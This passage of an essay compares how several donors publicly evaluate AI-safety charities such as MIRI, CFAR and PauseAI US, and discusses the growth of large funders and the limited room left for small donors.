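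MIRI's recent fundraising offers a rough test of his 2016 theory that donors respond to a fight between camps. If the theory is right, MIRI should have raised more after it began to oppose the leading AI companies openly, and its December 2025 fundraiser did set a record. According to MIRI, about 350 people gave, including 195 new donors, who supplied 38 per cent of the money from individuals.

The result is consistent with his theory but only weakly supports it. Far more people were worried about AI in 2025 than in 2016, and MIRI had not run a fundraiser for six years, so some supporters may have been waiting to be asked. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had also promised up to $1.6 million in matching money. About 71 per cent of the individual donations arrived on or after 25 December, including $582,427 on 31 December, and MIRI reported that many donors had rallied to secure the full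 match. A matching deadline can produce a rush like that whether or not donors feel part of a tribe.

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser's $6 million goal. Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Open Philanthropy, gave $10 million. That was more than five times the combined December gifts of individual donors, which averaged about $5,150 each.

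MIRI had relied on large funders for some time. In 2016 McCluskey could cite a single large grant from Open Philanthropy, but MIRI's *Top Contributors* now lists $15.9 million in total from that grantmaker. The next largest contributors are Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, with $5.4 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with almost $3.4 million. These totals include any matching funds the donations brought in.

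McCluskey prefers charities that large donors are likely to overlook, and by that standard MIRI is a much weaker candidate than it was in 2009. In 2016 he made a separate argument that a small donor has reason to support an organisation that already has a large backer, if the organisation is behaving well and other donors are punishing it for that. After the gifts of early 2026, MIRI described its finances as very strong for the next few years, so it would be hard to argue today that donors are punishing it.

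## How does his writing compare with other public charity evaluations?

McCluskey usually writes about a charity when he is deciding on a donation or explaining one, and he rarely covers more than a few charities at once. Other donors have published evaluations that cover more organisations, appear more regularly or give more financial detail.

The pseudonymous author Larks wrote the most systematic of these, an annual literature review and charity comparison published from 2016 to 2021. Larks read what each AI safety organisation had published that year, compared it with the organisation's budget, and looked at its reserves to judge how urgently it needed money. Readers could check the same papers and accounts and disagree. The method suited groups that publish research, but it worked badly for MIRI after MIRI began keeping most of its research private in 2018, and it could hardly have been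 used to assess CFAR's workshops.

Michael Dickens, a donor who also does research on AI policy, first argued in his 2024 and 2025 EA Forum posts that AI is the largest existential risk and that policy and advocacy are much more neglected than technical research. He then reviewed organisations that fit those priorities. The 2025 post covered fifteen, some in a single sentence, and ended with a plan to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests and letter-writing campaigns. Dickens attached a percentage to many of his beliefs in 2024 and listed what he had changed his mind about a year later, so readers can see which step of his argument to dispute.

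Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, listed eight gifts worth about $460,000 in *My 2025 donations (so far)* (Ngo, 2025), including $100,000 that Manifund had given him to distribute. His stated reasons are short. He gave $100,000 to Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, largely out of respect for Oliver Habryka's judgement, and $50,000 to a research group largely out of respect for Jan Kulveit's thinking. Readers can check the sums and follow what the recipients do with them, but they can't check his assessments of Habryka and Kulveit. Ngo also wrote that he would now halve his $100,000 gift to Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, and would not pay for a public debate in London that cost him about $25,000.

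Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog largely about AI, has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. His 2024 and 2025 surveys of nonprofits covered dozens of organisations and drew on grant applications that the public cannot read. In *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) explained that he had not had time to renew the survey. He gave a shorter update on his top picks, which follows a fundraising letter for Balsa Research, his own policy nonprofit. Balsa wants to repeal the Jones Act, an American shipping law. Its letter is unusually easy to check because it gives specific amounts. $250,000 would keep Balsa running and pay for an editor, $650,000 would let it grow as fast as it thinks realistic, and a full-time analyst costs about $150,000.

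| Author | Regular or occasional | Amounts disclosed | Organisations reviewed | Main criterion | Conflicts of interest declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCluskey | Occasional | Rarely | One to a few per post | Competence of founders, and neglect by large donors | Partly: his bias towards earning to give, his acquaintance with CFAR's founder |
| Dickens | Yearly in 2024 and 2025 | Yes | 15 in 2025 | Chance of winning a halt to dangerous AI development | Partly: mentions a report he wrote for Rethink Priorities |
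| Ngo | One list | Yes, for every gift | 8 recipients, no rejected candidates | Trust in particular thinkers | Yes: his OpenAI shares, his research discussions with recipients |
| Mowshowitz | Yearly in 2024 and 2025, shorter update in 2026 | Mainly what organisations need | Dozens in the surveys | A grant recommender's overall judgement | Yes: his role at Balsa |
| Larks | Yearly, 2016 to 2021 | Organisations' budgets and reserves | About 20 in later years | Published research relative to budget | Yes, including a past fellowship at MIRI |

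McCluskey discloses less about money than Dickens or Ngo, and he gives readers fewer alternatives to compare than anyone in the table except Ngo. He is better at explaining why he holds back from donating. He gives his reasons for rejecting OAK and for hesitating over the Longevity Research Institute, which a list of completed gifts would leave out.

### Policy, people or training

These donors worry about the same risk but support very different work. Dickens ranks policy advocacy above technical research, Ngo backs individual researchers, and McCluskey's largest known gifts paid for training in reasoning.

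Dickens's ranking depends on his pessimism about research. In 2024 his median guess was that making superhuman AI safe would cost about $100 billion and that the world would spend only about $1 billion. He argued that a research donation matters only if it carries total spending past the amount needed, just as a vote matters only if it breaks a tie. The chance of that would be practically zero if he were sure of both figures, but he is very unsure of both, so the plausible ranges overlap and some chance remains.

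With Dickens's own inputs, policy came out about three times as cost-effective as research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs pushed the ratio above 1,000, while assuming a nearly even chance of solving the problem without government action pushed it below one. Dickens admitted that he had chosen policy before he built the model, and that he would have adjusted the inputs if the model had given a different answer. He would have changed his mind only if no reasonable inputs gave the answer he expected. The model is therefore useful for finding the assumption that matters most, but it adds little evidence for his conclusion.

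One of those inputs now looks too low. A single funder, Coefficient Giving, expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 to technical safety, security and building the field. In Dickens's model, higher spending makes it more likely that research money will decide the outcome, but it also makes research less neglected, which favours his choice of advocacy.

Ngo used to suspect that the people who were right early about AI had been lucky. He now believes that a few people are far better than the rest and that the field is badly short of high-quality thinking. He has moved away from public outreach and has little interest in almost all the AI governance work that others in the community fund. His approach depends on a handful of researchers finding ideas that nobody else would, while Dickens's depends on many voters and legislators coming to support a policy.

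McCluskey agrees with Ngo about founders, but his case for CFAR assumed that CFAR could not tell in advance which workshop participants would matter. Ngo wrote that he had lost interest in recruiting many people and hoping that something good would come of it. He was not discussing CFAR, but the objection applies directly to it. Training a crowd to reach a few important people is wasteful if a donor can recognise them in advance, but if a donor can't, Ngo's gifts depend on a skill he may not have.

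All three also need their chosen method to work, and the evidence for that is thin. CFAR's randomised trial disappointed McCluskey. Dickens gave to PauseAI US in 2024 based on what he later called vague arguments. When he reviewed research on protests in 2025, he found it better than he had expected, but the good studies covered nationwide protests and he found no good evidence about small ones. Ngo's bets on individuals are too recent to judge.

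Dickens and McCluskey also differ over MIRI. McCluskey donated in 2016 partly to reward its move towards mainstream researchers, while Dickens likes its open campaign for a halt. Dickens prefers groups that "credibly and loudly signal" that the danger of misaligned AI is their priority, and he would rather work against AI companies than cooperate with them. He distrusts quiet groups because he thinks many people in AI safety promise to reduce the risk and then increase it. McCluskey is more worried about what loud groups will do to keep their donors. Both problems are real, and donors who try to avoid one will tend to fund groups prone to the other.

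### The money around them

These arguments now concern a field with very large budgets. Coefficient Giving, renamed from Open Philanthropy in 2025, says it directed more than $1 billion across all causes that year, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports AI funding of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on making AI safe.

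Much more may come from shares in AI companies. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued the seven founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their shares at $112 billion at that price. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund. The nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI holds 26 per cent of that company. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, valued that stake at about $130 billion.

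None of these sums is reserved for AI safety. The donors may prefer global health or animal welfare, and many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate of $370 billion in new charitable assets, which would yield roughly $40 billion a year if donors spent a tenth of it annually. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that nobody really knows how much of this money Coefficient will handle.

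### What a small donor can still add

Grantmakers' time is now scarcer than money. Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants and that they would soon direct more than $1 billion a year, or roughly $17 million to $33 million each. Ngo's $20,000 gift towards research conferences would be about a thousandth of one person's annual total, so a grantmaker with that workload has little reason to spend a week on it. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main limit and expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones.

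A small donor who already knows a project can give it the attention it lacks, as McCluskey did with CFAR in 2013. Dickens chose PauseAI US partly because no grantmaker supported it. He also heard from someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, that its political fund depended on small donors because the law caps each contribution, which prevents a billionaire from filling the gap alone.

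Small donors may also be a steadier source of funding. Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on the companies' valuations. If those companies' shares fell sharply, much of the new money would shrink at once, and donors who earn their income elsewhere would matter more.

The case against small gifts is also substantial, because many go to organisations that professionals already fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund matched Ngo's gift to Lightcone, though he had not known it would, and it was also supporting MIRI and Palisade Research, two of Dickens's favourites. When a large funder means to fill whatever gap remains in a charity's budget, a gift of $10,000 may just save the funder $10,000. That saving was useful when the funder had other good projects waiting for money, but it is worth less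 when the funder has plenty of money and too few staff to assess projects.

Large funders are also moving into the early-stage funding that McCluskey preferred. Coefficient now tries to create organisations it thinks should exist, and it approved $10 million for one new institute 12 days after the first conversation. Habryka, who has helped distribute more than $150 million in grants, has started a service to evaluate projects for newly rich donors. He argues in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the best evaluators don't want to work for a single philanthropist. Donors who use the service must still decide whether to trust him, which is the problem McCluskey had with professional evaluators in 2019.

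Some people have concluded that ordinary donors should not give to AI-risk charities. In *aaboyles s shortform*, aaboyles saw essentially no room in AI risk for gifts of the size non-wealthy people can make. A forum user found that ControlAI, a campaign group Dickens likes, was accepting only gifts of at least $100,000. Ngo went further, saying he did not want to encourage anyone to donate unless they already had a few million dollars, because he wants people with influence over the future to feel secure. One reader objected that this excludes nearly everyone in rich countries, let alone the rest of the world.

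That advice is too sweeping. PauseAI US could use small gifts whatever the size of Coefficient's budget, if protests and letters to Congress do some good. But a $5,000 donation to a well-funded research group probably adds very little if the donor chose the group for a reputation that every grantmaker already knows.

### Did McCluskey influence other donors?

A small donor can also matter by influencing where other people give. McCluskey hoped to do this with *Evaluating Donations to Cure Aging*, writing that the post might help others decide. There is little public evidence that his writing has done so.

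The clearest trace of McCluskey's writing in another donor's evaluation is a forum post of 1 April 2019 titled *My Q1 2019 EA Hotel donation*. The post, which received 120 points, linked to his comment against funding the hotel. The writer evidently thought the comment worth reading, but had donated anyway. The comment may have affected the size of the donation or the reasons given for it, but the link doesn't show whether it did. Two days later, someone linked to the comment again in the discussion where it had won the prize.

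Dickens has better evidence of influence. One reader of his 2025 post wrote that his work had inspired a large part of their donations, which came to almost $30,000 over the past year. About 70 per cent had gone to AI policy organisations, mainly Palisade. Dickens had given mostly to PauseAI US, so this reader had apparently used his reviews without copying his choice. McCluskey's posts are harder to use that way if a reader disagrees with him about CFAR or MIRI, because they discuss few other AI-risk charities.
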